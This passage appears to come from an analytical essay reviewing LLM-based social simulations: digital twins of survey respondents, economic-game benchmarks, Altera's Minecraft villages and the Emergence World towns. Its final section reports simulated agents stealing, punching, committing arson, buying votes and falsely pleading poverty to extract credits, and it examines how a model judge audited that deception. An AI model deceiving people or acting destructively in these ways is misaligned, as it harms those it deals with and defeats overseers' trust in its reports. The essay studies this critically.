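Simulations that don't use language models can also miss the variety of human movement. *Do simulated agents move like people?* (LaRock, Zhang and Hackl, 2026) compared 50,661 real trips from the same French survey with 53,716 trips from a conventional traffic simulation. Again the overall patterns were similar, but the simulated travellers made too few long journeys and their routes were easier to predict. They passed through 36% of the junctions on the map, compared with 45% for real travellers, even though the simulation contained more trips.

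Most geographic measures don't carry over to a sandbox town, which has a handful of buildings and no survey of its residents' journeys. Measures that don't depend on a map could still be useful. A town's log contains every agent's movements, so its designers could count how long agents stay at home, how many places they visit in a week and which activities follow which, and compare the results with time-use surveys. This would reveal an agent that hardly goes out, but it wouldn't show whether five guests is a realistic turnout for Isabella's party.

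### A person's own answers, two weeks later

Joon Sung Park, who led the Smallville project, has also tried to simulate particular people. The first version of this study, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, came out in November 2024 and used GPT-4o. Two years later, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) retitled it *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* and reran the simulations on Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model.

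The study simulates 1,052 American adults. Each talked for about two hours with an AI interviewer about their life and opinions, then filled in surveys, played economic games for real money and took part in five psychology experiments. To simulate a person, the program puts the whole interview into a prompt with up to four questions and asks the model to answer as that person would. These agents have no town, plans or memory stream, and they never meet each other.

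Two weeks after the first session, the participants did everything except the interview again. The repeat matters because people don't always give the same answer twice. They misread a question, hesitate between "agree" and "strongly agree", or simply feel different that day. No simulation could predict all of this, so a score of 100% would be an unreasonable target. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes the correction that Park and colleagues use:

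normalised accuracy = agent's accuracy / the person's own consistency

Suppose an agent matches Ann's answers to 68% of the questions, and Ann repeats 80% of her own answers two weeks later. The agent's normalised accuracy is 68/80, or 85%. Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* (2025) reports that agents reproduced participants' answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own.

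The two-week gap is a compromise. After two years, some people would really have changed their minds, which would raise the agent's score for reasons unrelated to careless answering. Park and colleagues found that their participants were more consistent over two weeks than people in the survey's long-term panels on 108 of 131 questions, so the standard was not unusually easy.

However, an agent can match a person's answers more often than the person repeats them. If Ann would say yes to a question on 80% of days and no on the other 20%, her answers on two days agree with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. An agent that always said yes would match her 80% of the time. A normalised score of 100% therefore doesn't mean that an agent captures everything predictable about a person.

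The new version gives these results:

| What the model received | Survey answers matched | Correlation with the person's personality scores | Average error in economic games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic facts only | 60.4% | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| The interview | 69.4% | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.95 | 0.21 |

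Dividing the averages gives a normalised accuracy of about 87% for the interview and 92% for the interview and survey together. Demographic facts alone give about 76%, which means that much of the headline figure comes from knowing details such as a person's age, sex and politics. The interview still adds nine percentage points of raw accuracy. Park and colleagues had removed 27 survey questions that closely resembled interview questions. By their count, participants stated the answer to about one in ten of the scored questions in their interviews and gave a basis for inferring about four in ten more. For instance, a participant who mentioned being a full-time student probably had no supervisor at work.

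Most of the interview was unnecessary, since randomly deleting 80% of each transcript lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

The agents did much worse on economic games, in which a participant decides, for example, how much money to share with a stranger or pay into a common pot. Predicting the average choice in each game for every person would have given an error of 0.28, and none of the simulations in the table did clearly better. The interview and survey data made the agents slightly worse at telling generous people from selfish ones. The agents also chose the option that maximised earnings too often, which Park and colleagues call hyper-rationality.

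This is the weakest result for anyone building a simulated town, because the games measure how people treat one another rather than what they say about themselves. Park and colleagues suggest that an interview captures the values people express but not how those values hold up when money or reputation is at stake.

Across the five psychology experiments, the simulations got the relative sizes of the effects nearly right, with a correlation of 0.92 for the agents that had both interview and survey data. But the effects were typically about five times too large. Agents in a simulated town could overreact to news in the same way. Isabella reacted in a sensible direction when she postponed her party because of swine flu, but nothing in that experiment shows whether the size of her reaction was realistic.

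Other groups have tried the same approach with different people. Twin-2K-500 is a collection of answers from 2,058 Americans to more than 500 questions each. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports an accuracy of 71.7% for agents built from these answers, or about 88% of the participants' own consistency. This is close to Park and colleagues' result. But the agents reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects the researchers tested.

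*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), a large study, is more critical. Its agents, modelled on real individuals, were only modestly more accurate than the same language model without any personal information, and their answers had an average correlation of only 0.20 with those of the people they represented. Accuracy can easily be high when correlation is low, because agents that all give the most common answer are often right, but their answers don't reflect how one person differs from another.

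Park and colleagues repeated some of these checks in their new version. With only demographic facts, an agent agreed with a generic simulation of nobody in particular on 75% of answers and with the actual person on 61%. With the interview and survey answers, it agreed with the generic simulation on 64% and with the person on 73%. Rich information about a person therefore does more than produce a plausible average American, at least for survey answers. (Three members of the team have since founded a company, Simile, that simulates human behaviour. The study's design and data collection came before it, but the revisions came after.)

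A designer could use such interviews to fill a town with residents who hold real people's opinions, which would be a better starting point than invented one-paragraph descriptions. But *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that the 85% covers questionnaires and set tasks, not interaction or behaviour over a long period. A town consists almost entirely of those two things. Participants' consistency with themselves can't serve as the benchmark for a town either, since nobody can ask a participant to live in Smallville for two days and repeat it two weeks later.

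### Ten neighbours and a party

Even if each agent's answers are nearly right, the town as a whole may be wrong, because the agents can be right on average while differing too little from one another. Suppose ten real neighbours rate how keen they are on a party from 0 to 10, and only those at 8 or above come. Their ratings are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, so the average is 5 and two people come. If the agents simulating them gave ratings of 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6, 7 and 8, each would be within one point of the real person and the average would still be 5, but only one would come.

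Suppose a simulation gets the average right but shrinks everyone's distance from it to 70% of its real size. The average is still 5, but the keenest neighbour drops from 9 to 7.8 and the next keenest from 8 to 7.1, so nobody comes. If the distances shrink to 87% instead, the keenest neighbour is at about 8.5 and comes alone.

The party is an invented example, but the two percentages come from Park and colleagues, who measured the spread of answers to each survey question. Agents given only demographic facts had 70% of the spread found among the participants, and adding the interview and survey answers raised this to 87%. An average or a count of correct answers would not have shown the missing spread.

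Agents' opinions also followed political ideology too closely. The average correlation between an attitude and a person's political ideology was 0.26 among the participants, 0.57 among agents given only demographic facts and 0.38 among those given the richer data. A simulated conservative was therefore more likely than a real one to hold every conservative opinion. In a simulated town, this could make political quarrels look more predictable than they are, with too few residents who agree with their neighbours on one subject and disagree on another.

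The effect depends on the language model. Park and colleagues found little shrinkage with the older GPT-4o when it had only demographic facts. A designer can't assume that a newer model will show less shrinkage, or that the results of checking one model will apply to the next.

### Good openings and wrong endings

Laboratory games test how agents respond to one another over time, which the GPS records and surveys do not. Economists and psychologists have run some of these games with people for decades. Bin Tareaf's *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (August 2026) tests twelve language models in five such games and compares them with the human results.

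In the public goods game, four players each receive 20 points a round for ten rounds and decide how many to put into a common pot. Every point in the pot gives each player 0.4 points, so it returns 1.6 points to the group but leaves the contributor 0.6 points worse off. People typically start by contributing about half their points and gradually give less, ending at around 15%.

The other games involve cooperation between two players, splitting a sum of money, guessing an opponent's choice, and agreeing on a name. In the ultimatum game, one of the splitting games, one player proposes a division and the other can refuse it, leaving both with nothing.

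For most of the games, Bin Tareaf set a margin in advance, such as ten percentage points either side of the average human contribution to the pot. A model passed only if the whole 90% confidence interval for its difference from people lay inside that margin. This is stricter than finding no statistically significant difference, which can happen because there is too little data.

Eight of the eleven models with complete data passed in the first round of the public goods game, but none passed in the tenth. By the end, seven contributed more than they had at the start, three contributed exactly the same, and only one contributed less, as people do. By contrast, a simple program with no language model gave roughly what the others had given in the previous round, and its contributions fell from 48% to 7%.

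The models matched people no better in the two-player cooperation game. People cooperate in about 20 to 50% of rounds on average, but two of the models almost never cooperated and the other ten cooperated in at least 73% of rounds. Letting players punish one another raises contributions among people, but it lowered the final contributions of four of nine models.

A good average could also hide a lack of variety here. Qwen3-14B, one of the eight models that passed, contributed 50% on average in the first round, with no measurable variation across thirty runs, so its agents almost certainly all contributed exactly half their points. They were still contributing half in the last round. Most of the benchmark compares averages, so a group like this can pass without any selfish or especially generous agents. Bin Tareaf acknowledges that a comparison with individual human decisions would be stronger.

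For the guessing game, the comparison does cover the whole distribution of answers. Each player asks for between 11 and 20 points and receives them, plus a bonus of 20 for asking for exactly one point less than the opponent. People's answers are spread out, with 17 the most common. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match, the closest model, Qwen3-32B, scored 0.06, and the others that Bin Tareaf reports ranged from 0.17 to 0.64. But Qwen3-32B also contributed far too little in the first round of the public goods game, so matching people in one game did not guarantee matching them in another.

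Bin Tareaf also changed details that should not matter. Listing the same two actions in the opposite order reduced Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points. When he wrote the persona as a table instead of a sentence, agents running on Phi-3, a small model, went from agreeing on a name in 90% of runs to never agreeing. Only 8 of 71 such changes in form had a significant effect, but a designer would not know in advance which ones.

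In the naming game, twenty-four agents met in pairs, and each proposed a name from a list of ten until nearly all of them were using the same one. With several models, the agents agreed from the first meetings, and Bin Tareaf first concluded that they hadn't negotiated at all. He then noticed that every agent saw the names in the same order, so he shuffled the list separately for each one. Most groups still agreed, but they took one and a half to two and a half times as long, so some negotiation had taken place. They also still settled on the same name in every run, because agents that share a language model share its preferences.

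The same could happen in a town where one model plays everybody. If all the residents end up liking the same café or supporting the same candidate, they may have persuaded each other, or they may have started with the same inclination. Giving each agent the options in a different order, or running different agents on different models, would help show which happened.

All twelve models were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, so the results don't show how the best current models would behave. The human figures come mostly from students and others in Western countries, and three of them rest on a single experiment. Even so, the repeated games are the closest of these tests to life in a town, because each agent's choices depend on what others did before. They suggest that an agent's convincing behaviour on the first day is weak evidence of how it will behave on later days.

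A real town doesn't have the fixed choices and pay-offs of an economic game, and a simulated town that runs freely has no human record to match. A designer could still stage such a game inside the simulation by asking Smallville's residents to contribute every week to repairing the café roof, then comparing their payments with those of people who had played for the same stakes. If the residents' payments rose where people's fall, the designer would know that something was wrong with how the residents respond to one another. If the payments matched, that would be evidence that the residents contribute to a shared fund as people do, but their gossip, friendships and parties would remain untested.

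## Project Sid: villages of agents in Minecraft

In 2024 a start-up called Altera set up a shared fund of this kind in a simulated village, where residents paid tax into a community chest. The village was in Minecraft, a video game in which players dig up materials in a world made of blocks and turn them into tools, food and buildings. *Project Sid* (Ahn, Becker and colleagues, 2024) describes the tax experiment and several others, including tests of whether villagers would divide up the work and how ideas spread among 500 agents. Altera's researchers worked from logs of what the agents said, planned and did. They had no records of real people to compare with and didn't ask viewers to rank anything.

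Robert Yang, a computational neuroscientist who had left MIT, led the company and aimed to build "digital humans". According to its investor Prosus (2025), Altera later took the name Fundamental Research Labs, moved its agents from games to ordinary computers at the end of 2024, and in 2025 released a desktop assistant called Fairies and a spreadsheet agent called Shortcut. In November 2026 Fundamental Research Labs (2026) described itself as the maker of Shortcut and announced that it had hired a former hedge-fund investor to help build AI tools for investors. Project Sid is best read as a record of what agents running mainly on GPT-4o did in 2024.

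### "Sure thing!"

Ahn and colleagues use an example to explain why groups of agents go wrong. Bob asks Abby for a pickaxe. The language model writes Abby's speech in one request and chooses her next action in another. She says "Sure thing!" but goes exploring. Each output is plausible, but the two are inconsistent. The mistake passes to Bob, who now believes he has a pickaxe and may try to mine with it.

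The simplest remedy is to have one request produce both the words and the action. Ahn and colleagues reject this because it would not scale to an agent that also has to control its gaze, facial expression and separate parts of its body. Their agents also had to answer human players quickly, so they could not pause a conversation to plan.

Their design, PIANO, has ten modules, including ones for memory, social awareness, goals, speech and physical skills. The modules run at the same time but at different speeds, and each reads from and writes to a shared record of the agent's state. Fast reactions come from small neural networks, while slower modules such as goal generation use a language model. In Mitchell (2025), *‘Digital humans’ in a virtual world*, Yang told the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell that many such modules are the same kind of model with different prompts, one "role-playing" theory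 of mind (the ability to work out what others think) and another planning. Because these modules all write plain English, the program can put one module's output into another's prompt.

A module called the cognitive controller keeps the agent's outputs consistent with one another. It makes the high-level decisions using only a selection of the shared record, a restriction Ahn and colleagues call a bottleneck. The program sends each decision to the other modules, including the one for speech. If the controller has decided that Abby will explore, the prompt for her reply to Bob includes that decision, and she should put him off instead of agreeing. The designers control what gets through the bottleneck, so they can make an agent sociable, for instance, by always letting social information through.

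This is a sensible answer to the pickaxe problem, but *Project Sid* doesn't test it. Ahn and colleagues don't report how often speech and action disagreed, with or without the controller, and even the stripped-down agents they used for comparison had the controller. A count of mismatches should include a broken promise of a pickaxe but not a daydream about a castle, because the designers didn't want every sentence to match an action. In *What is Project Sid?*, a post introducing the project, Altera explains that agents could also make small talk and share hopes unrelated to what they were doing.

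### An imaginary bagel

In Smallville, if the model wrote that Eddy was having a snack, he was having one. Minecraft separately tracks what each character holds and has eaten, so an agent can be wrong about itself. A villager asked what he is eating may answer "a bagel" when he is eating nothing. If that answer goes into later prompts, he stops looking for food.

PIANO's action-awareness module compares the result an agent expected with what happened in the game. To test it, Ahn and colleagues placed 25 agents too far apart to meet, gave them no items, and told them to explore and gather. After half an hour the agents had collected 17 different items on average. A few had fewer than five, often because they had started in a cave, and the best had 30 to 40, about as many as a person with some experience of the game. Agents without the module collected fewer. This is good evidence that comparing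 expected with actual results helps a single agent, and it doesn't depend on a model's judgement, since items can be counted directly. In longer runs, 49 agents together found about 320 of the game's roughly 1,000 items in four hours and then stopped finding new ones.

### Who likes the chef

The social-awareness module writes summaries of what other agents are like and how they seem to feel. In one test, an agent talked with three scripted characters, one of whom, Lila, was affectionate, then annoyed, then affectionate again. The agent's summaries of her followed these changes, but not when the module was removed. In another test, a chef with limited food gave more to the hungry characters he thought liked him. The characters in these tests expressed their feelings openly, so an agent had to read their tone but not infer anything hidden.

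Ahn and colleagues then let fifty agents with different personalities live together for more than four hours, or twelve days in the game. A language model rated how likeable each agent's persona was, then used the same prompt to rate the opinions other agents had formed of it. Among agents known to at least five others, the two ratings had a correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.62 without the social modules.

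The modules made more difference to the strength of the opinions. On the lines that Ahn and colleagues fitted to their data, an agent whose persona scored 9 out of 10 would get an average rating of about 7.7 from the others, and one whose persona scored 2 would get 5.1. Without the modules, the ratings would be 5.7 and 4.6. Agents without the modules could still tell pleasant neighbours from unpleasant ones, but they were lukewarm about everybody. Since both ratings started from the personas, the result shows that the agents were coherent, in that other agents could recognise their described characters.

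### Thirty identical villagers

For the experiments on work, Ahn and colleagues put thirty agents in one village for twenty minutes. All thirty had the same personality, the same knowledge of where to find farmland, ore, animals and trees, and the same goal of surviving together and creating an efficient village. Nobody gave them jobs. Every five to ten seconds, the program gave the model a summary of what the other villagers were doing and prompted it to decide whether to change the agent's subgoal. After the run, GPT-4o inferred a role from each group of five subgoals for each agent.

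The villages ended up with farmers, miners, engineers, guards, explorers and blacksmiths, and most agents kept the same role. When the researchers removed the social-awareness module, which let agents infer one another's goals, roles kept changing and the agents became more alike. They ran each version three times. All thirty villagers started out the same, so differences in personality could not have produced the division of work. The comparison shows that the villagers needed information about one another to specialise.

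Some of the stability came from the prompt, however, which told the agent to keep its subgoal unless it had none or had already achieved it. The prompt also included the instruction "You CANNOT BUILD. Do NOT choose to be a builder." Yet Ahn and colleagues describe builders making fences alongside the guards. Either some agents ignored the instruction, or GPT-4o called them builders when their goals were about something else.

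Huxiu's *AI替主人社交一个月，当了147次红娘* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, lists a common goal among the things specialisation depended on, but the researchers only changed the goal and never tested a village without one. A village told to create a military society produced scouts and strategists, and one told to create an artistic village produced curators and collectors. The agents worked out which jobs suited the goal they were given, but they did not become warlike or artistic by themselves.

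To measure how varied the roles were, Ahn and colleagues used entropy:

entropy = −(the sum, over all roles, of p × log₂ p)

Here p is the share of agents in a role. The paper doesn't specify the base of the logarithm, so the examples here use base 2, which gives entropy in bits. If all thirty agents are farmers, the entropy is 0. If 24 gather wood and six farm, it is 0.72, and if six roles have five agents each, it is 2.58. But thirty agents with randomly assigned roles would also have high entropy, so entropy alone cannot distinguish a working division of labour from random labels. It has to be read together with the evidence that the agents kept their roles.

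The role labels are also uncertain. GPT-4o classed an agent who wanted to set up an automated farm as an engineer, but Ahn and colleagues admit that "farmer" would have been just as correct. A model asked to name a role will find one in almost any list of goals, so some of the variety in roles may come from its choice of words.

Ahn and colleagues also checked the agents' actions, which are better evidence. Farmers gathered seeds and prepared land, artists picked flowers, and most actions were largely confined to one role. This suggests that the agents did what their goals described, whereas Abby's words and actions did not match. However, the researchers adjusted the counts for how common each action was, so a rare action that one fisherman performed twice could look as distinctive as work that a farmer did all day.

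Altera did not report whether villages with specialists ate better or lasted longer than villages without them. It found that agents made the fastest technical progress when they talked less and focused on their own goals, but these agents failed at tasks that needed cooperation.

### A tax cut

The tax experiment had 29 agents: 25 ordinary villagers, three influencers and an election manager who did not interfere. A written constitution required the villagers to put 20% of their possessions into community chests. Every two minutes they received a signal to pay and had twenty seconds to do it, with no police to enforce payment.

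Five minutes into the twenty-minute run, the program asked everyone except the manager what they thought of the constitution, what limited them and what should change. The manager, a GPT-4o prompt, turned their answers into amendments. The villagers voted yes, no or abstain on each, and the new constitution took effect at the halfway point. The influencers had fixed opinions. One of them, the warrior Thorin, was written to consider a 20% tax "incredibly high" and to want 5 to 10%. In other runs the influencers favoured higher taxes, and Lira, a miner, was written to want at least 25%.

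Ahn and colleagues ran each combination four times.

| Version | After the vote, with anti-tax influencers | After the vote, with pro-tax influencers |
|---|---|---|
| Full agents, constitution can change | Villagers paid less (in one run, 9% instead of 20%) | Villagers paid more |
| Full agents, constitution frozen | No change | No change |
| Stripped-down agents, constitution can change | Villagers paid more | Villagers paid more |

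In the run where payments fell to 9%, the new legal rate was 5 to 10%, the same range as in Thorin's persona. The researchers had therefore supplied the tax, the ballot, the invitation to complain and the new rate. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *AI created a Minecraft AI village with up to 1,000 inhabitants* credited the bots with implementing a taxation system, which overstates their role. The agents' contribution was that three of them talked to their neighbours, whose opinions changed and who then voted and paid accordingly.

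The most informative control is the frozen constitution. The influencers still campaigned, but payments stayed the same, so the villagers were following the written law rather than village opinion. The result may not carry over to twenty-five people with no tax inspector, since a language model trained to follow instructions might well obey a rate that the program gives it in writing. Nobody has tried the same set-up with people.

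The stripped-down agents are harder to interpret. Ahn and colleagues removed the social, goal and grounding modules together, so the result cannot show which of them persuasion depends on. Elsewhere they say these agents had only memory, physical skills and the controller. If that list is complete, the agents had no speech module either, and it would be unsurprising that nobody persuaded them. The researchers also ran no village without influencers, so we cannot know how the villagers would have voted without them. Twenty minutes is a short time to test a legal system, and *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) later ran towns with votes and laws for fifteen days.

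### Twenty priests

The largest run that Ahn and colleagues analysed had 500 agents, about 200 of them in six towns and the rest in the countryside between them. Runs with more than 1,000 agents overloaded the game server, and some agents stopped responding. Prosus describes Project Sid as 1,000 agents completing tasks more effectively together than they could alone, but the paper contains no such comparison.

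Twenty agents in the town of Meadowbrook were priests of Pastafarianism, a real parody religion that worships a Flying Spaghetti Monster. Their personas described them as unable to resist inviting others to join and good at connecting the religion with other people's interests. The researchers counted any other agent who said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster" as a direct convert, and any who said only "pasta" or "spaghetti" as an indirect one. Both groups were still growing after two hours, and the religion spread to more of the map as priests and converts walked to other towns.

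The count measures talk about the religion much better than belief in it. An agent who told a priest that he would never become a Pastafarian would count as a direct convert, and one who suggested pasta for dinner could count as an indirect one. Agents could move up a category but never down, so ten agents who mentioned the Spaghetti Monster once in the first hour and never again would still count as converts at the end. In Smallville, Park and colleagues had asked every character about the party and traced each yes to a conversation. Asking the villagers what they believed and checking whether they acted on it would have been a stronger test here too.

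The agents came up with other ideas without any priests. A language model summarised their goals over two hours into thirteen themes, including dance parties, meditation circles and pranks, and the researchers counted keywords for these themes in each agent's goals. Environmental projects were popular in Woodhaven and pranks in Clearwater. The countryside produced fewer such ideas, even per head. (One of the thirteen themes was "Oak Log Crafting Syndrome", an error in which agents fixated on a single material.)

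Ahn and colleagues take the differences between towns as a sign that each town passed on its own culture. This may be right, but there was only one run, and other explanations fit. Every agent knew that Woodhaven was in a forest, so many of them may have thought of environmental projects independently. Each town had about 33 agents with randomly generated personalities, so one town may have started with more pranksters. Agents who live far from anyone have less reason to plan a dance party, whether or not ideas spread by conversation. Repeating the run with the same agents in different towns would help separate these causes.

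Even a perfect count would have no clear use, a problem Yang himself raised with Mitchell. A village where one agent can convince everybody may be good at spreading culture or misinformation, and nobody can say how many religions a working society should have.

### Removing a part and recognising a whole

The ablations in *Project Sid* support claims about what happens inside the program. When agents no longer had summaries of their neighbours, their roles became unstable and similar. Payments stayed the same when the law did not change. In each case the researchers changed one thing and saw a difference, though a module's name can suggest more than the test establishes. The social-awareness module put information about other villagers into a prompt, so the result of removing it shows that agents used this information, but not that they reasoned about what their neighbours wanted or knew.

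The presence of farmers, guards, a constitution and a church in a village is weaker evidence. As with Itkin's simple stand-ins for Smallville's characters, a short program with no language model could produce the same pattern. If each villager took whichever job had the fewest people doing it, thirty villagers would spread evenly across six jobs and reach the maximum entropy of 2.58 bits. Language models could also reproduce the pattern from their training text, which is full of descriptions of villages, elections and missionaries. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that their agents therefore cannot show how democracy or money first arises. The prompts can also point agents towards the expected result, a problem that other researchers have since measured across 576 social simulations.

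A more demanding test would be to remove all the farmers halfway through the simulation. In a village with a real division of labour, the other agents should notice the food shortage, and some guards or artists should start to farm. The game's records of food and hunger would show whether they did so in time.

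## Emergence World: five towns run for 15 days

In May 2026 Emergence AI, a New York company that builds AI systems for businesses, published Emergence World, an experiment in which simulated agents made laws, traded and broke rules for fifteen days in real time. Project Sid's villagers, by comparison, lived under their constitution for twenty minutes. Akkil and colleagues ran the same town on each of four language models and on a mixture of all four to find out how much the results depend on the model. They worked mainly from logs of every action, vote and payment, which also let them check what agents said about their money against what they had.

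### Staying alive in town

Each town has ten agents and more than forty places, including a town hall, a library, a police station and homes. The towns follow New York's time and weather, and the agents can read real news and search the internet. They act through more than 120 tools, which are named actions the model can choose, such as walking somewhere, hugging a neighbour or writing a blog post. About thirty tools are always available. Others depend on the situation. For example, an agent has to be in the library to do research and at the police station to file a complaint. The software enforces these conditions, so a model can't get round them by writing that it has gone to the library.

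Every agent has three memories: a time-stamped record of events, a diary that it writes and can reread, and a list of its relationships, with a label and a level of trust for each neighbour. In Smallville the program decided which past events to put in the prompt, while in Emergence World the agent can also search its record of events by calling a tool.

The same ten characters live in every town. Kade takes risks that others avoid, Lovely looks after the town's traditions, Flora tries to control how money moves, and Mira runs social experiments on her neighbours.

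An agent's energy falls constantly, and the agent dies if it reaches zero, whereas in *Humanoid Agents* an empty need changed only a character's plans. To recharge, an agent must go home and spend credits, the town's money. Each agent starts with three credits. Every few days the agents present their recent achievements at a place called Victory Arch, and the others vote on who deserves a grant. Agents can also give each other credits or steal them.

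Any agent can propose a law, which passes if 70% of all the agents support it. The proposer's support counts automatically, so in a town of ten a proposal needs six more votes. An administrator, another language model the residents can't see, then carries out the decision. It can amend the constitution, add a tool, create a new agent or remove an existing one.

The rules forbid theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, but the prompts also suggest some of these acts. Besides energy, each agent has needs for knowledge, self-care and influence. The prompt lists punching and intimidating people among the ways to raise influence, then adds that physical violence is criminal. The role description for Anchor, the town's conflict mediator, recommends "physical confrontations". The description of the arson tool tells the model to "use it only if your character is driven to destruction, revenge,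 or chaos". Akkil and colleagues explain that they included such tools to create moral dilemmas.

### Five endings

The table combines the paper's figures with the crime totals from a post on the company's website. The mixed town had three agents on Gemini, three on Grok, two on Claude and two on GPT-5-mini.

| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes, company's post | Violations per 100 actions, paper | Articles added to the constitution |
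|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 4.6 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 5.3 | 12 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | about 1.4 (calculated) | 15 |

In the Grok town, Blackbox punched Anchor within hours of the start, and Anchor punched back. Just over an hour later Flora stole Anchor's credits. By the end of the first day five agents had broken the law, and within about four days all ten were dead. Agents die only when their energy runs out or the others vote to remove them, so punches can't kill. Akkil and colleagues don't report how the Grok agents died. Theft probably made things worse, since a thief takes everything the victim has, up to ten credits, and the victim then can't pay to recharge.

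The GPT-5-mini agents committed hardly any crimes and all died within seven days, because they neglected to keep up their energy. Some proposals reached the town hall, but nobody voted on them.

All ten Gemini agents survived, although their town had the most crimes and crime was still increasing when the run ended. The only other town where every agent survived had the fewest crimes. The Gemini agents also declared the most relationships, 43 out of a possible 90.

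Claude's agents passed twelve measures on the first day, including a tax on inactivity and a rule that public research claims must be testable. Over the whole run they cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98% of those votes were in favour, although the prompt told them not to vote for everything. Akkil and colleagues regard an approval rate above 85% as rubber-stamping.

The voting rule may explain part of this. A proposal passed automatically once six agents besides its author had supported it, and 332 votes on 58 proposals is 5.7 votes each. If voting stopped at that point, the last three agents rarely had a chance to object. Nobody measured whether the agents obeyed their 32 new articles either, whereas Altera could at least see how much tax its villagers paid. (Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, describes all 332 as votes in favour, which would make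 the approval rate 100%.)

The mixed town, where three agents survived, led the other four in public writing, with 360 posts, and in the range of places and tools its agents used. It also had the busiest and most unequal economy.

### 237, 352 or 600 crimes

Press reports mostly took their numbers from the company's post, in which Akkil and colleagues give 352 crimes for the mixed town. Desmarais (2026) repeats that figure in *AI agents turned to theft, intimidation and collapse in simulated worlds*. In the paper the total is 237, made up of 158 acts of violence, 24 thefts and 55 arsons. Neither the post nor the paper explains the difference. The paper's definition of a crime excludes failed attempts, so the larger figure may include them, or it may come from another run.

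The paper's counts don't quite agree. One table lists 28 arsons by Flora, but an account of her campaign elsewhere gives 56. The stated definition of a crime covers punches, thefts and arson, yet one of the three offences listed for Kade was a threat. A language model that read the logs reported 600 violations in the same town, because it also counted deception, failed attempts and an agent's note to itself about a theft. With so many ways of counting, only very large differences between towns mean much, and the difference between Gemini's town and Claude's is large enough.

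Both documents report that crime in the mixed town rose steeply and then levelled off. In the paper, Akkil and colleagues suggest that the behaviour may have run its course or that the agents had begun to restrain themselves. The company's post links the levelling off to the deaths of seven agents, which is a simpler explanation. Mira, who was removed from the town partly by her own vote, had committed 102 of the 237 offences.

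### A plea for one credit

Crimes are easy to count because each has its own tool, but agents lie with the same tools they use for ordinary conversation. Akkil and colleagues therefore looked for deception in two stages.

The researchers first gave all 70,489 logged actions from the five towns to a model judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, in batches of fifty. The judge decided whether each action broke a rule, and flagged 81 as deceptive. They then checked every flag against the town's records: the results of votes, the log of each agent's actions, and a ledger of all payments, thefts and grants.

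| Town | Flagged | Confirmed | False alarm | No record to check against | Declared experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 29 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Mixed | 28 | 12 | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini | 16 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 0 |
| Grok | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In 32 of the 39 confirmed cases, an agent falsely pleaded poverty. Typically, it told one neighbour after another that it had no credits and would shut down unless they sent it one, when the ledger showed that it had credits to spend. In the Grok town, Mira kept announcing that she was dying but never used the fifteen or so credits she held to recharge. The program writes each agent's balance into its prompt at the start of every turn, so the model normally had the correct figure when it wrote the message.

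The judge also flagged true statements. An agent in the Gemini town complained that Anvil had stolen five credits and committed arson, and the judge classed the complaint as a fabrication, although the ledger and the log showed that Anvil had done both. In the mixed town, all four flagged messages from Claude agents offered credits in return for votes. Vote-buying may be another kind of violation, but the messages contained nothing false.

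A judge that reads only the message can't do much better than this, because an agent with fifteen credits can make the same plea, word for word, as an agent with none, and a true accusation can sound like slander. An agent in Emergence World can't change its credit balance by talking about it, whereas the memories that Smallville's viewers could look up were themselves written by a model. A false rumour about Jennifer running for mayor could enter those memories as easily as a true one.

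The researchers could not check nine claims in the mixed town, most of which were boasts and stories. In one, an agent claimed to have rewritten the ledger. No tool allows that, so the claim was arguably false, which would make the number of confirmed cases slightly too low.

Records can show that a statement was false without showing that the speaker was lying. In the mixed town, the agents proposed creating a new resident called Lux, and the town hall marked the proposal as implemented. Kade and Lovely published a letter welcoming Lux, who never appeared. Akkil and colleagues list Lux, a made-up agent, as a confirmed case of misinformation in their audit, but the agents who mentioned Lux may have believed that the proposal had been implemented.

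The false pleas don't establish social reasoning either. Each agent's prompt includes roughly how many credits its neighbours have. An agent with fifteen credits that considered what its neighbours could see would have had reason to expect them not to believe it. Nobody checked whether the agents took this into account when they chose whom to ask.

Agents in the Grok town made about 25 offers to buy votes and five offers of bribes. Using the ledger, the researchers could confirm only two completed deals over votes and no completed bribes across all five towns. In one deal the agents exchanged votes and no credits moved, and in the other the recipient sent the money back.

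Claude's town had no crimes but the most confirmed deception, so it's risky to rely on one measure of safety. Claude's agents weren't necessarily the least honest, though, because an agent that makes the same false claim to five neighbours gets five flags. The 29 flags in Claude's town came from about six episodes. Claude's agents also had fifteen days to lie, while Grok's had about four. Akkil and colleagues recommend comparing rates instead of totals, but they don't publish the rates.

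The judge flagged nothing in Claude's town until the tenth day, so a one-week test would have shown no crime or deception there.

The eleven flags set aside as experiments came from the same town, whose laws rewarded testable claims. Anvil, for example, asked Spark to publish a claim both knew to be false, so they could measure how the others responded. Whether a lie encouraged by the town's rules should count as a violation depends on how "violation" is defined.

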